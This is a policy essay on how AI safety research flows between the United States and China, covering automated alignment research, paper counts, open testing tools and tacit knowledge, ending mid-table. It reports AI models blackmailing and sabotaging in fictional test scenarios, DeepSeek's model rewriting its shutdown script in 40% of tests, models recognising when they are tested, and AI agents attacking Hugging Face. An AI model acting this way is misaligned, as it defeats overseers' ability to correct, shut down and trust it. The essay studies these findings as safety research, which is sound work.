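In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 invent training methods to correct ten faults, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with disguised harmful requests. The agents worked on small open-weight models from Alibaba, Google, Meta, Microsoft and the Allen Institute for AI, and each attempt used about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The agents weren't allowed to copy answers from a stronger model, so most of their methods used the small model's own outputs. A rival could use methods like these without access to the best American models.

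For every fault, the agents' top method also worked on a test they had never seen, and the gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In separate week-long runs, agents reduced all ten faults together in two larger models from Zhipu and Alibaba. American researchers can therefore make Chinese models safer using only the published weights. But the agents searched for methods on each model separately, so their success shows that the search works on Chinese models. It is weaker evidence that a method developed for an American model would work on a Chinese one.

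Anthropic wrote that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities". Chen and colleagues' detailed results are less clear. With the best methods, general knowledge scores held steady or rose for eight of the ten faults, and mathematics scores for seven. But scores for following precise instructions fell for all ten, including by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Each of these falls was within the margin of error, because the test could reliably detect only losses of more than about 11 to 13 points.

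The falls look more significant together. If the methods had no real effect and the ten results were independent, the chance that all ten would fall would be 1 in 2¹⁰, or about 0.1%. The true chance is higher because some of the results come from the same model. Even so, the methods probably made the models slightly worse at following instructions, the skill that RLHF had improved so much in GPT-3. They seem to have done little or nothing to make the models more capable, at least on these three tests.

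Chen and colleagues also ran the agents on sycophancy without the initial review of published research. The agents closed 20.7% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score, compared with 29.4% with the review. There was only one run of each kind, but the difference is direct evidence that reading other people's safety research leads to better methods.

Kutasov and colleagues studied much larger models, all made by Anthropic. They wanted to stop Claude from misbehaving in fictional scenarios involving blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Training it on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in very similar scenarios reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When Claude also reasoned about its values in the examples, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on conversations in which Claude advised users on their own ethical dilemmas reduced the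 rate to about 1%, although these conversations were much less like the test scenarios. The model trained on them also did best on a broader audit.

The method's details mattered a great deal. Before training, the researchers had Claude rewrite each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document about how Claude should behave. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, so a rival that copied the general idea without the rewriting might gain very little. Kutasov and colleagues hope other laboratories can use similar techniques, but warn that undocumented details may matter and that other companies' models may respond differently.

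Lindsey is more pessimistic about how far alignment training carries over, even within one company. He wrote in December 2026 that it often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. If training Claude in one context doesn't reliably affect its behaviour in another, Chinese developers would have to test any borrowed method thoroughly on their own models.

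A method that does carry over may be used to instill different values. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a specification of how they should behave, then gave them all the same alignment training. The models could end up with different values, depending on the specification. A Chinese developer could use this technique with a specification that follows the government's rules on political speech. That might make the model more controllable, but Americans wouldn't necessarily approve of its behavior.

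### When a capability gain becomes an advantage for the rival

Bucknall and colleagues distinguish between safety research that makes everyone's AI more capable and safety research that helps a rival catch up with the leader. The same method can do either, depending on who already has it. Suppose an American model scores 100 on some test, a Chinese model scores 90, and a safety method would add 5 points to either. If both developers adopt the method at the same time, the gap stays at 10. But if the American developer invented the method and already uses it, the scores are 105 and 90, and sharing it reduces the gap from 15 to 10.

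Some methods also help one side more than the other. The small InstructGPT had less than 1% as many parameters as GPT-3, so it needed far less computing power to answer a question. Getting better answers from a smaller model especially helps companies that are short of chips, as Chinese companies are.

To use results like these in the decision model, one would have to convert test points into a change in the chance of leading. On the index that Raschka used, the best Chinese model was 31 points and 93 days behind the closed models, which gives a rough rate of three days per point. At that rate, a safety method that added 2 points to the Chinese model's score would shorten its lag by about six days. But the experiments on safety methods used other tests, often on small or old models, and nobody knows how their results would translate into points on this index.

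Even a precise measurement on the latest models would leave out much of the strategic effect. It couldn't show whether a Chinese company would adopt the method, whether it would then take more risks, or whether the Chinese army would trust AI with more weapons.

It also could not show how soon the company would have found the method without help. Chen and colleagues' agents cost about $4 an hour to run and needed an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best ideas from experienced human researchers, who had no chance to refine their proposals. If Chinese developers can run similar searches on their own models, sharing methods for well-understood faults would give them only a small head start in both safety and capability. Sharing would matter more for problems without a good benchmark, because the agents need a score to improve.

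## Measuring the flow of safety research between American and Chinese researchers

Some safety research already passes between the United States and China without either government deciding to share it. Researchers in the two countries write papers together, cite each other's work, change jobs and meet at conferences. Many of the available figures on this exchange come from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Others come from Concordia AI, the Beijing organisation whose count of Chinese safety papers came up in the LessWrong discussion.

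### Deciding what counts as a safety paper

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) uses its own models and metadata to sort a huge collection of papers into fields, including AI safety. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* calls the resulting numbers "fuzzy estimates".

Definitions of safety research also differ. CSET's *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* defines the field as "research to identify, prevent, and mitigate unintended behavior in AI systems". A paper on stopping a driverless car from misreading a road sign clearly fits. A paper on stopping terrorists from getting a model's help fits less clearly, since the terrorists intend the harm.

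Concordia AI does include misuse of this kind, but its definition is narrower in other ways. For *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), it counted only papers about "frontier" AI, mostly large general-purpose models and models for scientific research. It left out autonomous weapons, the protection of AI systems from theft, and many safety papers about smaller models. It also had to deal with Chinese using one term for both AI safety and AI security, so a Chinese paper on "AI safety" may be about keeping hackers away from a company's data.

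The number of Chinese safety papers depends heavily on how safety research is defined. Emerging Technology Observatory's (ETO) *AI safety* lists 6,772 English-language papers with Chinese authors from 2019 to 2024, an average of 94 a month. Concordia AI found nearly 15 a month in the six months before its May 2024 report. ETO's larger number probably includes much work that has little to do with controlling advanced AI. Robert Bosch, a German car-parts maker, ranks eighth among companies on ETO's list, ahead of the chip designer Nvidia.

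### Joint papers

Bucknall and colleagues used ETO's data to find out which countries' researchers write safety papers with Americans. China overtook the United Kingdom as the largest partner in 2017 and was still ahead in 2022, the last year with complete data. But a large majority of American safety papers had no foreign author.

The data come from a tool called the Country Activity Tracker. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* for the underlying dataset defines a paper as joint if its authors belong to institutions in different countries. A paper by researchers at New York University, Oxford and Peking University counts once for each of the three pairs of countries. A paper by a Chinese student and an American professor at New York University doesn't count, although it may transfer just as much knowledge.

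We can roughly estimate how many safety papers American and Chinese researchers write together. They co-wrote more than 46,000 AI papers in a decade, more than any other pair of countries, according to The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025). Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reports that 5% of American AI papers and 1% of Chinese ones were about safety between 2017 and 2021. If the share among joint papers was between these two, 460 to 2,300 of them were about safety, or 46 to 230 a year. Americans published about 1,700 safety papers a year between 2017 and 2021, so Chinese researchers would have helped write roughly 3% to 13% of them.

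The low end of this range is not far above 25 papers a year. ETO leaves out pairs of countries that fall below that threshold because it considers their numbers unreliable. With counts this low, assigning a few papers to the wrong country could change which partner came first in a given year, but such errors are much less likely to explain a Chinese lead that lasted from 2017 to 2022.

China's lead over Britain in co-authoring papers with Americans may simply reflect how many safety papers China produces. ETO counted 2.7 times as many Chinese safety papers as British ones from 2019 to 2024. If Chinese researchers appear on fewer than 2.7 times as many American papers as British researchers do, Americans work more closely with the British relative to each country's output.

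More recent evidence covers research of all kinds, not just AI safety. The Strategist, published by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, reports that the United States is still China's largest research partner, but their collaboration has declined since 2019. The decline is steeper relative to the number of papers published, which grew fivefold between 2005 and 2024. If safety research has followed the same pattern, the United States could remain China's largest partner in that field even as their collaboration declines.

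The Emerging Technology Observatory updated its *Country Activity Tracker* in December 2025. It had made a major revision to the data that October, according to the tracker's *Documentation*, so repeating Bucknall and colleagues' analysis today might give different results even for the years they covered.

### Who publishes and who gets cited

Unlike joint papers, citations might show which side learned from the other, because an author who cites a paper has at least come across it. The table combines ETO's figures for the four countries with the most safety papers from 2019 to 2024. Papers with authors in two countries count for both.

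| Country | Safety papers | Growth, 2019–2024 | Average citations | Top-cited papers | Share of the country's papers that are top-cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 66% | 48.1 | 1,643 | 13.9% |
| China | 6,772 | 365% | 35.5 | 916 | 13.5% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 139% | 32.3 | 264 | 10.2% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 119% | 37.8 | 313 | 12.7% |

China is quickly catching up with the United States in the number of safety papers published. Assuming output grew steadily in both countries, American researchers published three to four times as many as Chinese researchers in 2019, but only about 1.2 to 1.3 times as many in 2024.

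The average number of citations makes Chinese work look less influential than it probably is. Older papers have had longer to collect citations, and more of China's papers are recent because its output has grown rapidly. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The state of global AI safety research* avoids this problem in its figures for top-cited papers, which it defines as the most-cited 10% from each year. By that measure, a Chinese safety paper is almost as likely to be highly cited as an American one. Within the top group, American papers average 235 citations, compared with 172 for Chinese papers.

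In that earlier ETO analysis, 58% of top-cited safety papers had American authors and 20% had Chinese authors, a ratio of almost three to one. The newer shares are 30% and 16%, less than two to one. Some of this change may be real, but some probably comes from changes in ETO's data and methods. Missing information about authors' countries could lower both shares, but it would change the ratio only if it affected one country more than the other.

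The United States has a smaller lead in AI research as a whole than in safety research. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The state of global AI research* found American authors on 36% of top-cited papers and Chinese authors on 31%. The number of Chinese papers among the 100 most-cited AI papers rose from 33 in 2021 to 41 in 2024, according to Blockport's *US-China AI Gap Narrows; Safety Benchmarks Lag* (2026), a summary of Stanford University's AI Index. Chinese researchers therefore have relatively more to learn from American work on safety than from American work on other AI subjects.

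Multiplying the number of safety papers by their average citations gives about 569,000 citations for American papers and 240,000 for Chinese ones, so American papers received about 70% of the combined total. These totals don't show who cited whom. If researchers in both countries divided their citations of these papers in that proportion, Chinese researchers would give 70% to American work, while American researchers would give 30% to Chinese work. The flow would be lopsided even if nobody preferred papers from one country. Researchers may cite colleagues in their own country more often, which would reduce the flow in both directions.

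Chinese researchers probably do take more from American safety papers than Americans take from Chinese ones. Language is another reason to expect this, because Chinese researchers regularly read and publish in English, while most American researchers can't read Chinese. ETO's sources miss many Chinese-language publications, and counting them might show a larger Chinese contribution to safety research without showing much more of it reaching Americans.

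A citation is also weak evidence that anyone used a method. An author may cite a paper only to criticize it, or because a reviewer asked for it. An engineer at Zhipu could train a model with an American method without citing anything. Developers' adoption of released tools is better evidence of use.

### The growth of Chinese safety research

Concordia AI's counts are more useful than ETO's for tracking work on the most advanced systems because they use a narrower definition and include preprints, which researchers post online before a journal or conference accepts them. For its 2024 report, Concordia AI counted papers with substantial contributions from Chinese authors and found an average of 6 a month over seven months of 2023, then nearly 15 a month over the next six. Its July 2026 report counted about 36 in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output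 Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). The last two figures cover single months, which may have been unusually busy or quiet, but that can't explain such a large overall increase.

To identify the main research groups, Concordia AI looked at the last two or three authors on each paper, who usually guide the work. A group qualified in 2024 if at least one of its researchers was among these authors on three or more papers. Although Chinese researchers were publishing far more, the number of groups fell from 13 in October 2023 to 11 because Concordia AI had made the test much stricter. It removed five groups, merged two and added four.

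By July 2026, Concordia AI listed 28 groups, 20 of them at universities. If it still used the three-paper test, some of the increase in groups would follow automatically from the growth in papers, because a researcher who publishes more reaches three sooner. Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed institute, had co-written about one paper in ten.

The papers cover some of the same dangers that worry American researchers. In 2024, alignment was the most popular subject, and a group at Tianjin University had published a test for signs that a model seeks power or cooperates with other AI systems. This is evidence against the suspicion that Chinese safety research is mostly about political content. But Shanghai AI Lab had also published a test that measured both ordinary harmlessness and whether models followed Chinese values such as harmony. Concordia AI counts both tests as safety research, although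 an American who wants to help China prevent a disaster would care much more about the Tianjin test.

Concordia AI counted few Chinese interpretability papers, but it left out those that used small models, as it notes much interpretability research does. The low count could reflect that exclusion rather than a real shortage in China, so it isn't good evidence that American help would be especially valuable in this subject.

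Even so, the growth affects the argument for sharing. More Chinese researchers can now understand and adapt an American method, so published work is less likely to go unused. They are also producing more work that Americans could learn from. Both effects depend on contact between the universities, where most of the groups are, and the companies that build the models.

### Researchers who cross the border

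Some of the groups are hard to assign to a country. Concordia AI's 2024 list included ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, but the ByteDance researchers who did the safety work were in the United States. The list also included Microsoft Research Asia, an American company's laboratory in Beijing. According to Bucknall and colleagues, Bill Gates set up this laboratory in 1998 with Kai-Fu Lee as its first head. Lee later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI. The laboratory gave China experienced researchers, and its work also benefited other countries. In 2015, a team there led by Kaiming He introduced deep residual networks, which made it much easier to train AI models with many layers.

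The share of leading AI researchers working outside their home country fell from 55% in 2019 to 42% in 2022, according to figures from the think tank MacroPolo reported in EA Crux Project's *Geopolitics & Coordination*. These figures cover every nationality and every branch of AI, so they don't show how many Chinese-trained safety researchers work at companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, or how many have gone home. The fall could mean that more researchers are returning to their own countries, or that fewer are leaving in the first place. The difference matters for the flow of safety research because researchers who return to China from American laboratories take knowledge with them.

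Scarce jobs and funding may also push some independent safety researchers out of China and others into ordinary AI development. Nick Corvino argued in an October 2026 essay, which EconoTimes describes, that these researchers have few established full-time jobs and "basically no money".

Researchers also keep in touch after they move. WIRED's *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI* says its analysis simplifies how much the two countries share, because many Chinese-born researchers study in the United States and form lifelong friendships there. A spokesperson for NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, told WIRED that students and their advisers often continue to work together long after the student leaves. If a former student in Beijing asks an old adviser in California why a training run failed, the answer may be more useful than a paper, but no database will include it.

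Conferences make this kind of contact easier. In July 2026, Concordia AI held a safety forum at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, according to its newsletter, Wagner and Lindblad's *AI Safety in China* (2026). Speakers included the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of Bucknall's, the American sociologist Alondra Nelson, and Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab. They discussed open-weight models and self-improving AI. Speaker lists show that influential people from both sides attended the same event, but conversations between less famous engineers may do more to spread technical methods.

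### Company work that never becomes a paper

The companies that build China's most advanced models publish much less safety research than its universities. From 2019 to 2024, ETO counted 588 papers from Tsinghua University and 494 from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, compared with 162 from Tencent, 125 from Alibaba and 76 from Baidu. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu were not among the ten companies with the most papers. They are younger and smaller than Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu, but they make some of the models that Americans worry about most.

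Leading Chinese AI companies publish few safety test results. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine of these companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It could match published safety results to only 31 of them, and only nine of those had results by the day of release. The companies averaged 95 releases each, so many of the models were probably minor versions that didn't need separate tests. The companies may also have tested models without publishing the results. American companies sometimes publish more, but according to Blockport, the AI Index found that most leading models lack standardized public measures of safety.

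Paper counts could understate or overstate the flow of safety research because they leave out unpublished work at companies. A Chinese developer might apply American methods to every model without disclosing it, or its engineers might ignore the safety papers that local universities publish.

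## Open publication and open-source tools: what is available and who uses it

Chinese AI companies publish few safety papers, but some results of tests on their models are public. These results can show whether the testers used tools that foreign researchers released.

### Releases that anyone can use

In May 2024, the UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI) put *Inspect*, its software for testing AI models, online for free. The licence lets anyone copy, modify, distribute or sell it, according to TechRepublic's *U.K.’s AI Safety Institute Launches Open-Source Testing Platform*. A developer in Beijing can therefore use Inspect without permission or an agreement between the British and Chinese governments. The UK government's announcement, *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform*, included the hope that the global AI community would use it.

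The owner of an open tool can't choose who benefits from it. In October 2022, the United States stopped exporting the most powerful AI chips to China. ChatGPT came out the next month, and Chinese laboratories hurried to build their own models. Many of them started from Meta's open-weight models, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*. They could use these models despite the chip restrictions because Meta had released them to everyone.

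The owner of an open-source tool can't take it back after releasing it. If AISI removed Inspect from the internet, anyone with a copy could keep using and improving it.

Bucknall and colleagues think a state could share techniques that stop an AI system from copying or improving itself without human approval, provided the techniques reduce the risk worldwide and reveal nothing sensitive about the state's companies or national security. A laboratory that publishes such a technique has to consider what any reader, including criminals, might learn from it, while a government that gives it to only one rival just has to consider what that rival might learn.

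Open release avoids some of the legal problems of direct contact. In 2025, the American government put Zhipu on the Entity List, which restricts exports to particular foreign organisations. Inferential Gap (2026) notes in *The Chinese lab getting serious about AI safety* that Western organisations will now worry about the legal risks and bad publicity of working with Zhipu. But Zhipu's engineers can download a public tool without contacting its makers.

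### Tools for testing a model

A developer could use the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* to test whether its model would help a burglar. The developer supplies a dataset, such as 200 requests for help with break-ins. A part called a solver puts each request to the model, and can also hold a longer conversation or let the model use tools such as a web browser. A scorer then marks the answers, either by comparing them with a correct answer or by asking another AI model to grade them. The developer can run the same test on a different model by changing one setting.

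The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also helped build a shared library of ready-made tests for Inspect. The library includes most of the benchmarks that leading developers commonly report. AISI says organisations that test models often struggle because they lack shared standards of measurement. If two companies write their own versions of a test, their scores may differ because of the code rather than the models. AISI later published some of its working methods in *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, though no public guide can include all of a team's know-how.

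Singapore's *Project Moonshot*, also from 2024, combines ready-made tests with tools for red-teaming, in which people try to get a model to misbehave. Its web interface suits companies that use AI but have few specialists.

Anthropic's *Petri*, released in October 2025, automates much of red-teaming. A researcher describes a situation in a sentence or two, such as the model discovering fraud at the company it works for. One AI model, the auditor, plays the other people in the situation and makes up the results of any tools the tested model tries to use. Another model, the judge, reads the conversation and scores it for behaviour such as deception or flattery. A researcher can try dozens of ideas in the time it would take to build one test by hand.

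Petri works best when the auditor and judge are highly capable models. A Chinese company, which can't easily use the best American models, might have to use an open-weight model such as Kimi. That would probably make the audit somewhat weaker.

Public tests also let outsiders find faults in a rival's models. *A Safety Report* gives results for American and Chinese models on established benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had the highest average, with about 92% of its answers safe. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL scored 45% on BBQ, a test of social bias. Alibaba could use that result to decide what to fix, but it would need to check the cause first, because a low BBQ score may partly reflect weak reasoning.

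### Tools for inspecting and filtering

Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024) helps researchers look inside Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models. A model's internal activity at any moment is a long list of numbers, each of which may help represent many ideas. Gemma Scope consists of small networks, called sparse autoencoders, that separate this activity into thousands of features, some of which correspond to recognizable ideas. Researchers can study or alter one feature at a time.

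Gemma Scope's networks work only with the Gemma models that Google trained them on. A student in Shanghai can use them to learn the method and do original research, but a Chinese company would have to train a new set for its own model.

Meta's *Llama Guard* (2023) is a classifier, a language model that labels a user's request or a chatbot's answer as safe or unsafe. A company can use it with almost any chatbot, including a Chinese one, and block whatever it labels unsafe. The company doesn't need to retrain the chatbot, though it may need to adjust the classifier for its own rules and languages.

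Open tools can help people remove a model's safeguards, but keeping the tools private would do little to prevent this now that so many open-weight models and papers are public.

### Releases from China

Alibaba's Qwen team released its own classifiers, *Qwen3Guard*, in September 2025. They work in 119 languages and have a third label, "controversial", for material that some companies would block and others would allow. One version checks an answer as the chatbot writes it, so it can stop a dangerous answer partway through. American and Chinese companies can download both Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard.

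Shanghai AI Lab has published a *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, written with Concordia AI, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*. It has also published a roughly 100-page report assessing the safety of about 20 Chinese and Western models. Import AI, a newsletter about AI research, said the findings resembled those of Western laboratories. Americans who doubt a Chinese company's statements about its own model can compare them with the lab's results, although the lab has state backing and may not be completely independent.

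In August 2026, Zhipu launched OpenVuln, a service that scans software projects for security flaws and helps their maintainers fix them. Zhipu said its GLM-5.3 model had already found nearly 2,500 flaws in real software. The company records in a public ledger whether it has disclosed each one. Much of the world's software uses the same open-source code, so fixing a flaw that Zhipu finds may protect Americans too.

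Americans have also benefited from a Chinese model that wasn't designed as a safety tool. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in 2026, Hugging Face used the model to work out what had happened, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models. It’s About Compute*. The model was GLM-5.2, which had refused none of SaferAI's hacking tasks. The lack of refusals makes it useful to criminals, but may also have made it useful for studying an attack.

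Chinese releases of open-weight models will probably continue. China introduced new AI export controls in October 2026, but Wagner and Lindblad wrote that these did not mean the end of open-weight models.

### Evidence of use in China

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment*, published in November 2026, covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, manipulation and loss of control. Concordia AI chose the tests, ran them and interpreted the results. DeepSeek paid a fee agreed in advance and could not change or veto the findings.

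Two of the tests, Agentic-Misalignment and Shutdown-Resistance, appear to be those that Anthropic and Palisade Research, an American non-profit, published under the same names in 2025. If so, a Chinese company learned about its model's faults partly from American safety research, without any agreement between the two countries.

Some of the faults were serious. In 40% of the relevant shutdown tests, DeepSeek's model rewrote the script that would have turned it off. Guardrails, which are extra protections around the model, reduced this to 12%. Attackers who adapted their methods to the model lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, and guardrails recovered 18 to 47 points, depending on the type of risk. Classifiers like Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard are a common type of guardrail, so open tools could make a company's online service much safer. They would do much less for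 the open-weight version, because the people who download it decide whether to use them.

Publishing tests also has a drawback. In the assessment, Concordia AI found that DeepSeek's model often recognized that it was being tested, especially on Agentic-Misalignment and Shutdown-Resistance, and warned readers to interpret those results carefully. Models learn from text on the internet, which now includes many descriptions of well-known tests. A model may behave well because it recognizes the test, so researchers have to keep inventing new ones. They might keep some of these private and publish only the software for running them.

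DeepSeek's decision to pay for the assessment is a change from what critics had described. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, a LessWrong post from before the assessment, criticized Chinese companies for neither testing new models for dangerous capabilities before deployment nor following published safety policies. DeepSeek may still be testing too late. If "0813" in the model's name means 13 August, Concordia AI's results came out more than three months later.

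Zhipu also seems to have borrowed American ideas. In July 2026, its co-founder Tang Jie told employees that the company planned to spend about 10 billion yuan ($1.5 billion) on mechanistic interpretability, which aims to work out step by step how a model produces its answers. Anthropic's co-founder Chris Olah pioneered the field. Tang also wrote about "superalignment", OpenAI's name for the problem of controlling AI much smarter than people, and noted that developers had delayed releasing leading models because of the risks.

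A month later Zhipu delayed part of its own release of GLM-5.3, offering the model to some customers first and planning to publish the weights only after more safety tests. On its own service, it added a classifier and a monitor that reads the model's reasoning. Inferential Gap's view is that no Chinese developer had explicitly staged a release for safety reasons before, but that Zhipu would have done better not to set a date for releasing the weights. Zhipu could have copied for free a policy that Thinking Machines Lab, an American company, had published, under which a staged release doesn't have to end with public weights.

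These examples are stronger evidence that American ideas and tests reach China than that Chinese companies use any particular tool. A company can run Inspect or Petri on its own computers without saying so. Even public download counts would not show whether an engineer tried a tool once or used it on every model.

### How many developers publish test results

Concordia AI's 2026 report on AI safety in China found that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety test results with any of their releases over the past year, according to Thorbecke (2026) in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*. SemiAnalysis found that only 3.6% of Chinese releases had published results. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Concordia AI counted companies and SemiAnalysis counted releases. A company that published results for just one of its 95 models would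 be counted as publishing in Concordia AI's figure, but its rate by release would be about 1%.

SemiAnalysis also found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 of the 857 releases, according to China Economic Review. Only 13 releases had some safety disclosure but no test result that SemiAnalysis could match to the model. So the low figure isn't mainly due to companies publishing results in a form that is hard to match.

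CAICT, a Chinese state think tank, has found serious risks in Chinese models but reports most of the results anonymously, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. The public therefore usually can't tell how each company did. CAICT's tests have covered subjects such as whether a model seeks power. But its update for the first quarter of 2025 reported only on hallucination, or making things up, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*.

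It seems no one has counted American releases using the same method as either Chinese count. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI usually publish safety results with their main models, though perhaps not with every minor version.

The closest comparison is *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, grades companies on their safety work. Anthropic came first overall and OpenAI scored highest for assessing risks. DeepSeek, the American company xAI and France's Mistral all failed, with Mistral last. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, the podcast host Nathan Labenz accepts that Chinese safeguards are weaker than the best American ones. But he says OpenAI and Anthropic account for most of the difference, and the other American companies are not far from the Chinese ones.

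### Why companies don't do more

Companies might neglect safety work because they don't know how to do it, lack the staff and computing power, or have little reason to bother. Sharing research helps most when they don't know how.

Lack of knowledge is probably not the main obstacle to basic testing in China. Concordia AI, CAICT and Shanghai AI Lab know how to test for serious risks, companies can hire a tester, as DeepSeek did, and Inspect's instructions are free. Chinese companies may know much less about how to correct the faults that tests find, since an outside tester who shows that a model resists being shut down may not know how to correct this through training. American research on training methods could therefore be more useful to them than another test.

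A shortage of staff and chips probably explains more. Testing takes engineers away from improving models, and a company with few chips has to choose between running tests and training its next model. Zhipu announced its interpretability plan around the time it raised about $4 billion by selling shares, and Inferential Gap suggests that the new money made such spending easier. Shared tools can reduce both demands, since a library of ready-made tests saves engineers from writing their own and a small classifier needs little computing power. But AISI can't give Zhipu the chips to run these tools. Tencent and Alibaba also appear in SemiAnalysis's count, though they are much richer than Zhipu.

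The index grades suggest that incentives matter a great deal. xAI received a failing grade even though it can read the same papers as Anthropic, hires from the same pool of American engineers and has an enormous supply of chips. It also fell from fourth place to seventh while Meta, with access to the same public research, rose from sixth to fourth.

Zhipu's record also suggests a lack of incentive. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, it became the only Chinese AI company to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. By the deadline in February 2025, an independent tracker had found no evidence that Zhipu had carried out the commitments in any of their five areas. It did more in 2026, after its models had become more dangerous and it had gone public. Inferential Gap says that worries about lawsuits and the company's reputation probably contributed.

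Sharing can change what a company does by lowering the cost of safety, as in Varian's model, though it can't make the company care about safety. A developer that would not spend six months building a classifier might spend a week installing a shared one. Published results can also embarrass companies that have none. CAICT weakens this pressure by anonymizing most results, so customers and journalists can't tell which company did badly.

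The Chinese government could do more to change developers' incentives. Its early rules were mainly about political content, but according to Thorbecke, Concordia AI has found that concern is moving from what AI systems can say to what they can do. Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that Chinese authorities began building a national safety benchmark in July 2026. It is meant to address problems such as data leaks and hallucinations, which are quite different from a model rewriting its own shutdown script. If the authorities add tests for loss of control and require companies to publish the results, Chinese developers will have a much stronger reason to use the foreign tools they can already download.

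## Unpublished know-how: evidence from laboratories and nuclear history

A Chinese developer that downloads Inspect or Petri gets the software but not its builders' experience of which results to distrust, which settings matter, and what went wrong before the published version worked. If a safety method depends on that experience, a rival could read every American paper and still be unable to use the method.

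The chemist Michael Polanyi introduced the term "tacit knowledge" for this kind of know-how. Even algebra has a tacit part. A teacher explains how to solve an equation but doesn't need to explain that an *x* written in chalk means the same as an *x* written in ink.

### Laser builders who couldn't work from papers

The best-known evidence comes from *The TEA Set* (1974), by the sociologist Harry Collins. In 1970, a Canadian defence laboratory announced a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure, after keeping it secret for two years. Its scientists then published papers, spoke at conferences and received visitors from around the world. By the summer of 1971, seven British laboratories had built one of these lasers or were trying to. Collins interviewed people at all seven, and later at the North American laboratories that had helped them.

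The laser was a good subject because it either worked or it didn't, so Collins could tell whether knowledge had passed from one laboratory to another. It wasn't especially difficult to build, and someone who had already built the simpler version could make another in a few days.

Nobody Collins spoke to had managed to build the laser from written sources alone, even with unpublished reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had learned from another that had a working laser, through visits, phone calls or staff exchanges. Twice, people tried to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser, and both attempts failed.

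Secrecy was part of the reason. One of the Canadian scientists said that an article is "always enough to show that you've done it" but not enough for anyone else to repeat it. The British universities competed with one another, and their scientists often answered a visitor's questions truthfully while volunteering nothing. A visitor who didn't know what to ask could leave thinking the hosts had been completely open.

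But the experts also left things out because they didn't know what mattered. One laboratory's laser worked because of a property of its transformer that people then thought insignificant. Another laboratory received equations for shaping the electrodes, got the impression that the shape had to be very precise, and found the electrodes impossible to make. A second British laboratory had filed its electrodes roughly to shape and an American one had used aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins thought cooperation could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

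The most helpful British laboratory belonged to the government and was far ahead of the universities, so it had little to lose by teaching them. American AI companies are only months ahead of Chinese ones, and will probably behave more like the universities than like that laboratory. Teaching also takes time. One of the laser's inventors travelled 86,000 miles in a year to give talks, and development stopped for that year. An AI company that sent its best safety researchers abroad would have to do without them while they were away.

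Collins warned that his example was probably unusually favourable to his argument, because the field was new and the work was experimental. A later case involved scientists on opposite sides of the Cold War. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001), Collins reports that it took Western scientists until 1999 to repeat Russian measurements, made about 20 years earlier, of how slowly vibrations die away in a sapphire crystal. He blames missing tacit knowledge for at least some of the delay.

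### Designing nuclear weapons

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, use the historical record and weapons designers' recollections to argue that tacit knowledge is also crucial to building a nuclear bomb. In a summary for The Independent, they describe how the physicists of the Manhattan Project expected the hard part to be producing plutonium or enriched uranium. Eugene Wigner thought the bomb would be so easy to design that he advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory at Los Alamos. The laboratory ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

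MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that if nuclear weapons designers stopped work and trained no successors, the weapons would in a limited sense be "uninvented". A government that wanted them again would have documents but would have to rediscover much of the craft. Similarly, an AI company that lost its safety team might no longer be able to use some of its own methods.

Know-how may still not be what a country lacks most. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis asks how essential it is to the spread of nuclear weapons. He writes that a state also needs enriched uranium or plutonium, processing plants, money and somewhere to test. Without either material, a country has little use for an experienced designer. Similarly, an experienced safety researcher may be little use to a company that can't spare the chips for safety work.

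### What an AI laboratory knows but doesn't publish

A company could send a rival some of its unpublished safety knowledge in a file, but sharing the tacit part would require people to work together.

| Unpublished knowledge | Could the laboratory write it down? | What else a rival might learn |
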